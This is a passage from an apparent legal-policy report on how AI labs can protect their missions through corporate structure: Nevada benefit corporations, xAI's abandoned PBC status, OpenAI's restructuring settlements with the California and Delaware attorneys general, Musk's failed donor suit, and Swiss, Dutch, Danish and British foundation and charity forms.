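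Nevada's separate law on benefit corporations offers founders more than its ordinary company law. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* lets a company declare that one public benefit, such as safety, takes priority over other interests. The company's charter can also let a named outsider, such as a charity that studies AI risk, sue if the company neglects its purpose. A single director may sue too, so a board member outvoted on safety could take the matter to court.

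These rules would suit a trust like Anthropic's, which holds one special share. In Delaware that share is too small a stake to support a suit over how the company balances interests. Nevada requires only 2% of a class, and the trust would hold all of its class. Ending benefit status requires approval by two thirds of every class, so the trust could also veto that alone.

On paper, a Nevada benefit corporation with a named enforcer protects a mission better than a standard Delaware PBC. But the enforcer cannot win damages for a failure to create public benefit, and directors are still presumed to have acted properly. Founders would also rely on elected judges who have far fewer company cases to guide them than Delaware's judges do. Nevada is worth considering for founders who mainly fear that nobody will be able to object if the company neglects its mission, but those who expect disputes over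 complicated share classes have good reason to prefer Delaware's Court of Chancery.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how little Nevada's benefit law achieves when the people in control lose interest. *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's SilverFlume business portal, dates the formation of X.AI Corp. to March 9, 2023. The company became a benefit corporation with the aim of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Those words come almost directly from Nevada's definition of a general public benefit and committed xAI to nothing specific about AI.

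The Decoder also overstated Nevada law when it wrote that an outsider had to assess xAI every year. The company assesses itself against a standard that an independent body developed, and nobody has to audit the result.

xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts from a CNBC report based on state filings. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own mission. A summary of the CNBC report on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still describing it as a PBC in court filings a year later. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, only days before the change.

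Nevada required the holders of two thirds of the shares in every class to approve the change. That would be a serious obstacle for a listed company with scattered shareholders, but xAI was young and privately held. Later that month, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The filing was public, but CNBC did not report the change until August 2025.

xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, then acquired xAI in February 2026. An encyclopedia article from the following month, *xAI (company)*, describes xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary.

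Even if xAI had kept its benefit status, few people could have enforced it after the takeover. Apart from xAI itself and SpaceX, which would have been its only shareholder, only an xAI director, owners of at least 5% of SpaceX, or someone named in xAI's charter or bylaws could have sued. Of these, only an outsider named in the charter or bylaws would have been clearly independent of Musk.

### How far does California's company law reach?

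If a lab in San Francisco moves its legal domicile from Delaware to Nevada or Texas, California can still try to apply its own company law to it. When a company from another state meets the tests in section 2115, the California rule at issue in the VantagePoint merger case, California seeks to apply its rules on merger votes, directors' duties, elections, dividends and access to records.

Some of these rules could weaken a mission lock. If a company with 100 or more shareholders of record adds a clause requiring more than a majority vote, California generally caps the requirement at two thirds and makes it lapse after two years unless shareholders renew it. Such a company therefore could not add a clause requiring 80% approval for any change of purpose. California also lets minority shareholders concentrate their votes on one board candidate, which could give investors a seat that the founders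 meant to control. A special class of shares could still elect its own directors.

Section 2115 exempts companies listed on the main American stock exchanges, which has included Anthropic since its public offering in November 2026. The section can still apply to a private lab whose business and shareholders are mostly Californian, whether the lab is registered in Delaware, Nevada or Texas.

California's rule on company records applies to any company that has its main executive office in the state or keeps its records there, regardless of its ownership or sales. In 2020 a shareholder of Juul Labs, a Delaware company then based in San Francisco, tried to use the rule to inspect the company's books. Delaware's Court of Chancery refused, because it regards a shareholder's right to inspect records as an internal affair that Delaware law governs.

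Companies can make a clash between the two states less likely with a clause requiring shareholders to bring internal disputes in Delaware. A shareholder of EpicentRx, a Delaware company run from California, argued that such a clause was invalid because Delaware's Court of Chancery has no juries. In 2025 California's Supreme Court held that the lack of a jury was not enough to make the clause unenforceable. The ruling didn't settle whether section 2115 is valid, but it makes it more likely that a Delaware judge will decide that question.

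California's courts have kept more control over disputes that affect the wider public. Alexander Lidow, chief executive of International Rectifier, said the board had forced him out for complaining about how investigators treated employees in Japan. The company was based in California but incorporated in Delaware, and it argued that Delaware law governed the removal of an officer. In 2012 a California appeal court applied California law instead, because punishing someone for reporting possibly illegal or harmful conduct goes beyond a company's internal affairs. An AI executive in San Francisco who lost their job for objecting to a dangerous release could make the same argument, wherever the lab was incorporated.

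## Who can enforce the mission when it is disputed, and in which court?

A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous to go to court themselves. American states therefore rely on the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, to act for those people. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because its non-profit parent is domiciled in Delaware and headquartered in California. In 2024 and 2025, both reviewed its plan to restructure, and either could have sued to stop it.

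### Who may sue over a charity's purpose?

The mission of OpenAI's non-profit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice therefore said in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. Jennings is elected by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people. If people outside the state believe that OpenAI has betrayed its mission, their main remedy is to write to her office, as it is for most people in Delaware.

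California lets a few more people sue. Under Corporations Code section 5142, a charity's officers and directors can sue over a breach of charitable trust, meaning a failure to use the charity's assets for their declared purpose. Anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back, can also sue. A donor whose written agreement entitles them to their money back if the charity changes its purpose would probably qualify, but someone who simply made a gift would not. The attorney general can also let a private person bring the case by granting them "relator status".

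A dissenting director is a valuable enforcer because directors see documents that outsiders do not. A Californian appeal court held that directors who sue must drop the case if they lose their seats, which would have let a board end a lawsuit by removing the director who brought it. The Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed that decision in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023; summary on Justia). The statute that lets directors sue covers California's own non-profit corporations, however, so a director of a Delaware charity could not count on it. Even where it applies, a director probably has to sue before leaving the board.

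Other people must show a "special and definite interest" in the charity to sue, a test from a 1987 Californian case that *Turner v. Victoria* (Midpage) cites. This rule protects charities from endless lawsuits by their critics, but the public usually has to depend on the attorney general's willingness to act.

California's charity supervision act also lets the state's attorney general supervise charitable corporations from other states if they are "doing business or holding property in this State" for charitable purposes. The attorney general may investigate whether such a charity is following its declared purpose, question its directors under oath and demand its records. According to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's non-profit registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the state's charity register the following year.

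A charity can acquire a second supervisor by working outside its domicile. An ordinary company doesn't face the same supervision of its purpose. Anthropic, for example, has no charity in its structure, so no attorney general has this kind of authority over its mission.

### OpenAI's restructuring, from plan to settlement

From 2019, OpenAI ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that its non-profit managed. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors' returns were capped at up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

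In 2024 OpenAI decided to replace this structure. Jennings opened a review on October 9, after news reports about the plan. The Markup (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta, a competitor, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December, urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI published its proposal on December 27. A PBC would have run the business, and the non-profit would have lost control of it but had money to pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

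On April 9, 2025, a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to sue. They wanted OpenAI to pay full value for the charity's assets and hand them to an independent non-profit. They cited the conversion of Californian health charities in the 1990s as precedent. One of these, Blue Cross of California, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). More than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, also asked both attorneys general to intervene, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025).

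The petitioners first had to explain why California should have authority over a Delaware corporation. They accepted that Delaware law governed internal matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California had the closer connection to the charity's assets because OpenAI had built them up there. They relied on Alexander Lidow's case against International Rectifier, which is an imperfect precedent for a dispute about charitable property because it concerned alleged retaliation against a whistleblower. The supervision act was a stronger basis for their argument because it expressly covers charities formed outside California, but it does not settle which state's law defines the directors' duties.

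OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) avoided the question, saying that arguments about Bonta's authority and the choice between the two states' laws were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both offices. This was prudent, because a challenge to Bonta's authority would have antagonised an official who could block the deal, and a concession might have bound OpenAI in later cases.

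The lawyers did contest the petition's other claims, arguing that the health-care cases depended on a statute specific to health facilities, and that the charity's main asset was its stake in the for-profit subsidiary, which nobody had diverted. They also pointed out that OpenAI had already changed its plan. On May 5, ten days before the reply, it had announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Beaty (2025) reported for the Associated Press that chief executive Sam Altman attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

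Voting control alone would not have protected the mission, as Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, explained in a letter to the attorneys general. By default, a PBC's directors must balance profit against the mission, whoever appoints them. If the non-profit dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements would owe the same duty and might make the same choice. The attorneys general could not solve this problem, because their authority covered only the non-profit's board. If that board gave up power over the business, the attorneys general would lose theirs too. Shareholders could still sue, but the campaigners knew of no reported case in which any had enforced a Delaware PBC's mission. They asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to give the mission priority in the PBC's charter.

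The two offices also used the charity's mission to press OpenAI about its products. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to the board that the mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this requirement. They could not have made that argument to a PBC without a charity above it.

The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that $19 billion in investment was at risk. OpenAI responded that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Both accounts could be true, since executives can discuss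 a move without planning one.

Leaving California would have been a weak legal defence. Moving the headquarters would not have changed the domicile, so Delaware's review would have continued. California could still have claimed authority over past transactions and over assets that remained in the state. The threat to leave was more serious politically, because the state stood to lose jobs and tax revenue.

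Altman later wrote that, two weeks before the settlement, he had told Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if the state sued. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, by a journalist critical of the restructuring, contrasts this with what executives had reportedly told the Wall Street Journal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path* summarises later Journal reporting that described Altman's promise to stay and expand in the state as one of the assurances that secured approval.

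Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged both attorneys general to reject the plan even after OpenAI offered the non-profit a stake worth $100 billion. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had in effect been a for-profit business since at least November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. The attorneys general nevertheless allowed the restructuring, with conditions, on October 28, 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC, worth about $130 billion.

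### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between the attorney general and the non-profit. The PBC is not itself a party, so if it broke a promise in the memorandum, California's most direct claim would be against the non-profit.

Clause 1 commits the non-profit and the PBC to having their headquarters in California. The promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the non-profit board's ability to advance the mission. If the directors honestly concluded that the mission required a move to Texas, they could argue that clause 1 allowed it. Clause 19 would require the non-profit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to the move, but it does not give the attorney general a veto.

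The non-profit must give the same notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change in the PBC's mission, or any material reduction in its own special rights as a shareholder. Three weeks is a short time to review a deal worth billions and prepare a lawsuit, but the period doesn't begin until the attorney general has all the material facts. The non-profit must also pay reasonable costs for outside experts.

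Clause 19 does not mention a change of domicile, so OpenAI could arguably reincorporate the PBC in Nevada without notifying California, as long as its headquarters did not move and the new charter preserved the mission and the non-profit's rights. Delaware would be more likely to learn of the change, because Jennings obtained a promise of advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

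The memorandum divides authority between Delaware and California without specifying which would prevail in a conflict. Under clause 5, Delaware law governs the duties of the non-profit's directors. In clause 6, OpenAI accepts that the non-profit operates and holds charitable assets in California. California's authority over out-of-state charities depends on those facts, so OpenAI would find it hard to deny that authority. Clause 24 sends disputes about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

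A California judge might therefore have to decide whether directors had met Delaware's standard of loyalty. Jennings could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to rule on the same conduct, and the memorandum does not prevent the two courts from disagreeing.

| Complaint | Who can bring it | Likely court | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The non-profit's directors neglected the mission | Delaware's attorney general | Court of Chancery | Delaware |
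| The non-profit misused assets held in California | California's attorney general | Californian state court | California on supervision, Delaware on directors' duties |
| The non-profit broke the memorandum | California's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | The memorandum, with Delaware law on directors' duties |
| The PBC's directors struck the wrong balance | Shareholders with a large enough stake, including the non-profit | Usually the Court of Chancery | Delaware |
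| OpenAI broke the conditions of a gift | A donor with an enforceable interest | State or federal court, depending on the parties and claims | The law that governs the gift |

Clause 8 goes furthest in protecting the mission. It requires the PBC's charter to make directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. For these decisions, this rule replaces a PBC's usual balancing duty. Suppose delay would cost billions in revenue, so the board releases a model that its safety staff consider dangerous. The usual test would probably excuse an informed board, but OpenAI's directors could not use the lost revenue to justify the release.

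Directors could defend an early release as good for the mission. The OpenAI Charter, the organisation's published principles, states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Directors could argue that falling behind a less careful rival would make the world less safe. A court would then have to decide whether this was their real reason or a cover for commercial pressure, and the directors' emails and minutes might matter more than the wording of the charter.

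The non-profit also keeps a safety and security committee, which can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but not serve as a PBC director. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, or if the non-profit failed to remove PBC directors who were undermining the mission. In both cases the attorneys general would be enforcing the duties of the non-profit's board, since they have no general power over a PBC's business decisions.

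In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. That promise depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights, so the memorandum does not give OpenAI general protection from lawsuits. It has no expiry date, and OpenAI cannot withdraw without the attorney general's written consent, though a future attorney general could agree to end it.

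Delaware's conditions are nearly the same as California's. Jennings's office spent more than a year on its review and hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. It obtained the same commitments on the non-profit's control, the priority of the mission in safety decisions and the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain matches most of the Californian clauses to paragraphs in Delaware's statement, including those on regular meetings, 21 days' notice and payment for experts. Jennings's announcement did not mention where OpenAI should have its headquarters.

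This difference reflects what each state had to lose. The preamble to the California memorandum refers to thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. Delaware's governor celebrated that OpenAI had kept "calling Delaware its corporate home" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

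### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission as a donor

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission without either attorney general. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court in northern California a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). His claims at trial included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of using his donations to build a business that enriched them.

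Musk sought $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

California refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue as a relator, so he had to rely on his own rights. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations were not specific enough to create one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also noted that the non-profit's stake in the business was by then worth roughly $200 billion, but the value of the stake does not show whether the business was still serving the charity's purpose.

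On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation in Oakland, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not resolve either question. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In Musk's OpenAI suit, the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reports that Musk first sued four years after his last contribution. Such time limits often depend on when the claimant learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong, so the date of a gift alone does not show whether a claim is too late.

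Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would have difficulty, because whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that the court had made no finding on breach of charitable trust. He is correct, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

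The case shows how hard it can be for a donor to decide when to sue. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, including the 2019 subsidiary, its deals with Microsoft and the 2024 restructuring plan. A donor who sues after the first stage may be unable to show much harm, but waiting until the last may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general has ten years to bring charitable trust cases, and so is much better placed to deal with gradual change.

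A private enforcer may also have other motives. Musk runs a competing AI business, and his company xAI dropped its own public benefit status while he was in court with OpenAI. Such motives help explain why disapproving of a charity generally does not give someone the right to sue it, though they do not make a claim wrong.

### Did the attorneys general settle for too little?

Supporters of the settlements compare them with the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the non-profit's control. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed an agreement that kept a non-profit in charge while giving the company room to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The non-profit also eventually got a larger share of the company, 26%. In January 2025 it was reportedly going to receive about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates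 at 9% to 19%.

Stronger support comes from Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring. It counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It also thought the new agreements might lead to closer supervision in practice, because they require regular meetings and give officials specific promises to enforce.

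Critics instead compare OpenAI's current structure with its previous one. The mission used to take priority over profit in every decision, but now does so only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticises this limit because matters such as lobbying may not count as safety or security. The non-profit, which used to manage the business, now mainly chooses the people who manage it.

OpenAI's non-profit has also lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps, which could have been worth far more than its shares if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Instead, it will receive extra shares if the public benefit corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That gives the non-profit a financial reason to favour rapid growth, even though its safety committee may have to slow the company down.

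The power to choose directors is weakened because the same people can sit on both boards. At the time of the settlement, Kolter was the only non-profit director who was not also on the PBC's board. The agreements required only one more separate director within a year. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition that opposed the deal, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent. Obsolete questions the board's judgement on three directors who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth.

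Other shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain found a provision in the PBC's charter that lets holders of two thirds of the shares remove directors, though shareholders other than the non-profit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They could use this provision against directors who put the mission ahead of returns. The non-profit's 26% stake makes such a vote difficult to win, but that stake could shrink as the company issues more shares.

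The critics also object that no judge examined whether the restructuring served the mission. The petitioners could ask Bonta to sue but could not make him. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff argued that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal. Musk's own case was then decided on a question of timing. Obsolete contends that the law allowed the restructuring only if it advanced the non-profit's mission, and that the decision became political because both attorneys general are elected.

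Supervision made a difference, as the supporters say. OpenAI reversed a published plan after talking to the two offices, and its chief executive gave those talks as a reason. A PBC with no charity above it could have made a similar change with its shareholders' approval. But the critics are right about how much the non-profit gave up, and outside safety decisions the settlements preserved its control mainly in name. A lawsuit might have saved more of the old structure, but it might also have failed, since OpenAI had serious defences and no court had decided a comparable case about an AI charity.

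Having two supervising officials reduced the chance that one would approve the plan without scrutiny, but it did not give outsiders a way to challenge a settlement that both accepted. Each official also had reasons to keep OpenAI in their state, whether for its jobs or its incorporation there. The outcome of a dispute over a mission meant to benefit the whole world therefore depended on two officials who answer to voters in their own states.

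Outsiders will also struggle to judge how firmly the two offices enforce the agreements. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a non-profit board committee twice a year. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish what they discuss, so an attorney general could persuade OpenAI to abandon a plan, or take no action on a breach, without the public knowing.

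The PBC must at least publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain suggested other signs to watch, such as whether the safety committee gets full-time staff and whether the non-profit appoints a chief executive independent of the PBC. It also expressed hope that the attorneys general would require written reasons whenever the committee rules on an important release. Without records from the time, the attorneys general would find it very hard to prove that the committee had put profit before safety.

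## Which legal forms outside the United States can hold a mission?

Most of the forms founders could choose abroad have no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of the organisation, but it also cannot sell shares. An AI lab that needs investors would usually have two layers, like the invented lab in Zurich, with an ownerless body to hold the mission and a company below it to raise money. The forms differ mainly in how easily the people in charge can rewrite the purpose and whether any outsider can stop them.

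### Swiss foundations and associations

The board of a Swiss foundation runs it and, under most charters, chooses its own new members, but it cannot change the foundation's purpose alone. Under Article 86 of the Swiss Civil Code, it must ask a state authority, which may agree only if the original purpose has changed so much in meaning or effect that the foundation has plainly become estranged from the founder's intentions. A board's preference for a more profitable purpose does not meet that test.

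Article 86a lets founders reserve a right to have the foundation's purpose changed once ten years have passed since they created the foundation or last used the right. They cannot sell this right or leave it to their heirs, and if the founder is a company, the right ends after 20 years at the latest. Ten years is a long time in AI. A founder who fixed a purpose in 2016, before anyone had built a large language model, could not have used the right until 2026.

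A Swiss foundation may own a trading company, and one in Geneva owns the watchmaker Rolex. It is harder for a foundation to control a company and also be exempt from tax. Switzerland's federal tax law treats a large shareholding as charitable only if keeping the company going is secondary to the charitable purpose and the foundation does not manage the business. The foundation could probably elect the lab's directors under this rule. A standing power to halt a model's release, like the one OpenAI's non-profit gave its safety committee, looks more like management. Founders who want the foundation to have that power should ask the tax authority first or accept that it may have to pay tax.

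The Swiss association is looser, because its members control it through a general meeting and no state authority supervises its purpose. Members can vote to change the articles of association, but under Article 74 no member can be forced to accept a new purpose, and Article 75 gives a dissenting member one month to challenge a resolution that breaks the law or the articles. The mission's safety therefore depends on how committed the members are. If the only members are five founders and all five change their minds, there is no dissenting member to bring a challenge.

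### Why W3C passed over Geneva

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, compared a Swiss association with an American charity before it chose a domicile. For more than two decades, W3C had no legal existence of its own and consisted of contracts between its members and four host institutions: MIT in the United States, ERCIM in Europe, Keio University in Japan and Beihang University in China.

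Tobie Langel, a web standards consultant, made the case for Switzerland in *Setting up W3C as an association based in Geneva, Switzerland* (2019). He rejected a foundation because the legislation was complex and burdensome, and because foundations are designed to administer endowments. An association already resembled W3C, since its general assembly matched W3C's committee of members and its elected committee matched W3C's advisory board. Registration cost only around $700, and a local firm would charge well under $10,000 a year for an address and accounting. The law required a full external audit only if the association exceeded two of three limits for two years running: 10 million francs in assets, 20 million in turnover and 50 full-time staff.

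A Swiss association can have subsidiaries, although Langel also wrote that it cannot. Such a restriction would rule it out as the parent of an AI lab. The football federation FIFA, one of Langel's examples of a large association, owns several companies, including the one that runs its museum in Zurich. The Civil Code requires an association's purpose to be non-commercial but lets it run a business in support of that purpose.

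W3C nevertheless proposed to become an American charity near Boston. This was the least disruptive choice because it already had staff at MIT and hoped to keep its offices there. W3C (2019) acknowledged two drawbacks. People might think it was retreating from its global commitment, so it planned to have an international board that would track where staff were hired. An American organisation would also find it hard to qualify for EU funding, so W3C planned to leave European grants with ERCIM. Any single domicile would have raised the first problem to some extent, because an organisation that incorporates in one place "loses some status as a global organization". Incorporating in several places adds cost and complexity.

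The World Wide Web Foundation, a related charity, was registered in both Switzerland and the United States from 2010, but began dissolving its Swiss entity in 2013. Langel blamed the charity's tax problems on its legal form as a foundation.

W3C had hoped to start work as a legal entity in January 2021 but did so two years later (W3C, 2023). Under the 2019 proposal, an amendment to its bylaws would need a majority of the whole board and a majority of the directors whom the community had elected. This part of its protection against a change of course depended little on the country, and an AI non-profit could write the same double vote into its bylaws in most places.

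W3C is only a partial guide for an AI lab because it is funded mainly by membership fees, has no investors and does not sell a product that governments want to control. Still, its experience suggests that existing staff, offices and funders can matter more than a close legal fit.

### The Dutch stichting

A *stichting*, the Dutch foundation, has no members or owners. Under Book 2 of the Dutch Civil Code, its purpose may not include paying its founders or the people who run it, and may include paying others only if the payments serve an idealistic or social aim. It may own companies and run a business, and Dutch companies commonly use one to hold voting shares.

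Dutch law lets founders decide how firmly to fix the purpose. The board can change the articles only if the articles allow it, so founders can withhold this power, grant it outright, or require a named outsider's consent. If they withhold it and the purpose later produces results that nobody could reasonably have wanted at the start, the founder, the board or the public prosecutor can ask a court to amend the purpose. The court must stay as close as possible to the existing one.

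No regulator routinely supervises a stichting's purpose, though the tax authority checks those that claim charitable status. The public prosecutor can demand information from the board when there is serious doubt that it is following the law and the articles. The prosecutor or any interested party can also ask a court to dismiss a director for neglect or other serious reasons. The category of interested parties is broader than the list of people who may complain about a Swiss foundation, and a judge decides case by case who qualifies. A research partner with a contract might qualify, but someone whose only connection is a concern about AI probably would not.

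A stichting can also protect a company without normally holding shares in it. In 2013 the Mexican group América Móvil wanted to take over KPN, the Dutch telecoms company. A stichting set up to protect KPN used an option to buy preference shares, which gave it nearly half of the votes, and América Móvil withdrew its bid within two months. An AI company could give a stichting a similar option, to be used if a buyer threatened its mission. But Dutch courts expect such a defence to be proportionate and to allow time for negotiation, so the protection would not be permanent.

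### The Danish enterprise foundation

Denmark has a statute for foundations that own businesses, the Act on Enterprise Foundations of 2014. The founder must give up the assets irrevocably, and the founder and close relatives may not make up a majority of the board without official permission. The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations and can remove board members. The board can propose a new purpose, but the authority has to approve it. Outsiders can complain to the authority, though they have little prospect of suing on their own.

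Some of these foundations control very large listed companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than those sold to the public. An AI lab would need this arrangement, since it lets a company raise money from investors without handing them control.

The foundation has used that power, even though it holds a minority of the capital. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors of Novo Nordisk, one of Europe's most valuable companies, said they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how quickly to renew the board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over the company's board the following month. The foundation wanted the change because it thought the company had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market, a complaint an ordinary investor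 might also have made.

### How do foundation-owned companies perform?

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies on risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits or market value. These results do not support economists' earlier expectation that companies without profit-seeking owners would do badly because nobody at the top gains personally from good management.

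In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owners. That stability would help a lab that might have to give up revenue for a year to test a model properly.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen then asked why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) covers 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measures "managerial distance", roughly how separate a foundation's leadership is from its company's, for example whether the same people sit on both boards. Companies with more distance were more profitable. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance makes a foundation's board see the company much as an outside investor would, and judge it by its results.

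For a mission-driven lab, this finding supports keeping the two boards separate, which OpenAI has largely not done. But it also suggests that foundation-owned companies do well partly because their foundations care about profit. All these studies measure financial results, stability or survival, and none tests whether a foundation made its company give up a large profit for its purpose. A brewery or drug company rarely faces that choice in the form an AI lab might.

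Some of the stability of foundation-owned companies may also come from selection, since founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. Such companies can often fund their growth from profits rather than by selling new shares. If a company growing on Anthropic's scale sold new shares, no foundation could buy enough of them to maintain its percentage.

A foundation's charter can limit how many new shares its company can sell. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. In 2007 the foundation had the charter changed so that it needed to own only a quarter of the capital, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. The following year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

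An AI lab could probably use the Danish model to keep control, if the foundation has shares with extra votes from the beginning and its charter sets no minimum for its share of the capital. The model's financial results are much weaker evidence for a lab, because most of the companies behind them did not need outside money at anything like the rate a leading lab does.

### British charities and companies

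A charity in England and Wales must have only charitable purposes and benefit the public. Its trustees, who are usually unpaid, control it, and the Charity Commission supervises them (Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators). The Commission can open an inquiry, suspend or remove trustees and appoint a temporary manager. This makes it a more active supervisor than an American attorney general, who mostly has to go to court. Like the Swiss authorities, it generally leaves matters of judgement to the board.

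If the charity is a company, it can change its purpose only with a 75% vote of its members and the Commission's written consent. Under the Charities Act 2011, as amended in 2022, the Commission considers the original purpose, how similar the new purpose is, and whether the new purpose would be suitable and effective in current conditions. That last factor makes the British test easier to meet than the Swiss one. A charity for AI research could argue that its purpose had become ineffective without showing that it had drifted from its founder's wishes.

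Section 115 of the same act allows the charity, any trustee or "any person interested in the charity" to sue over how the trustees run the charity. Most claimants first need permission from the Commission or, if it refuses, from a High Court judge. The attorney general can also sue. A single dissenting trustee therefore has a route to court that a director of a Delaware charity might lack in California.

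A charity can own a trading company, which typically donates its profits to the parent. If investors also own part of the company, the trustees have to make sure that any private gain is incidental to the charity's work. They must also be able to justify the financial risk. A charity whose only large asset is a majority stake in a loss-making AI lab would invite questions from the Commission on both points.

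Founders who do not want charity regulation can use a company limited by guarantee. Instead of shareholders, it has members who each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. If its purpose is something other than benefiting its members, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote that purpose. Members can change the purpose by a 75% vote. The articles can make this harder, but the members can always remove the extra requirement if they all agree. No public body supervises the purpose, so enforcement depends on the members, who can ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf.

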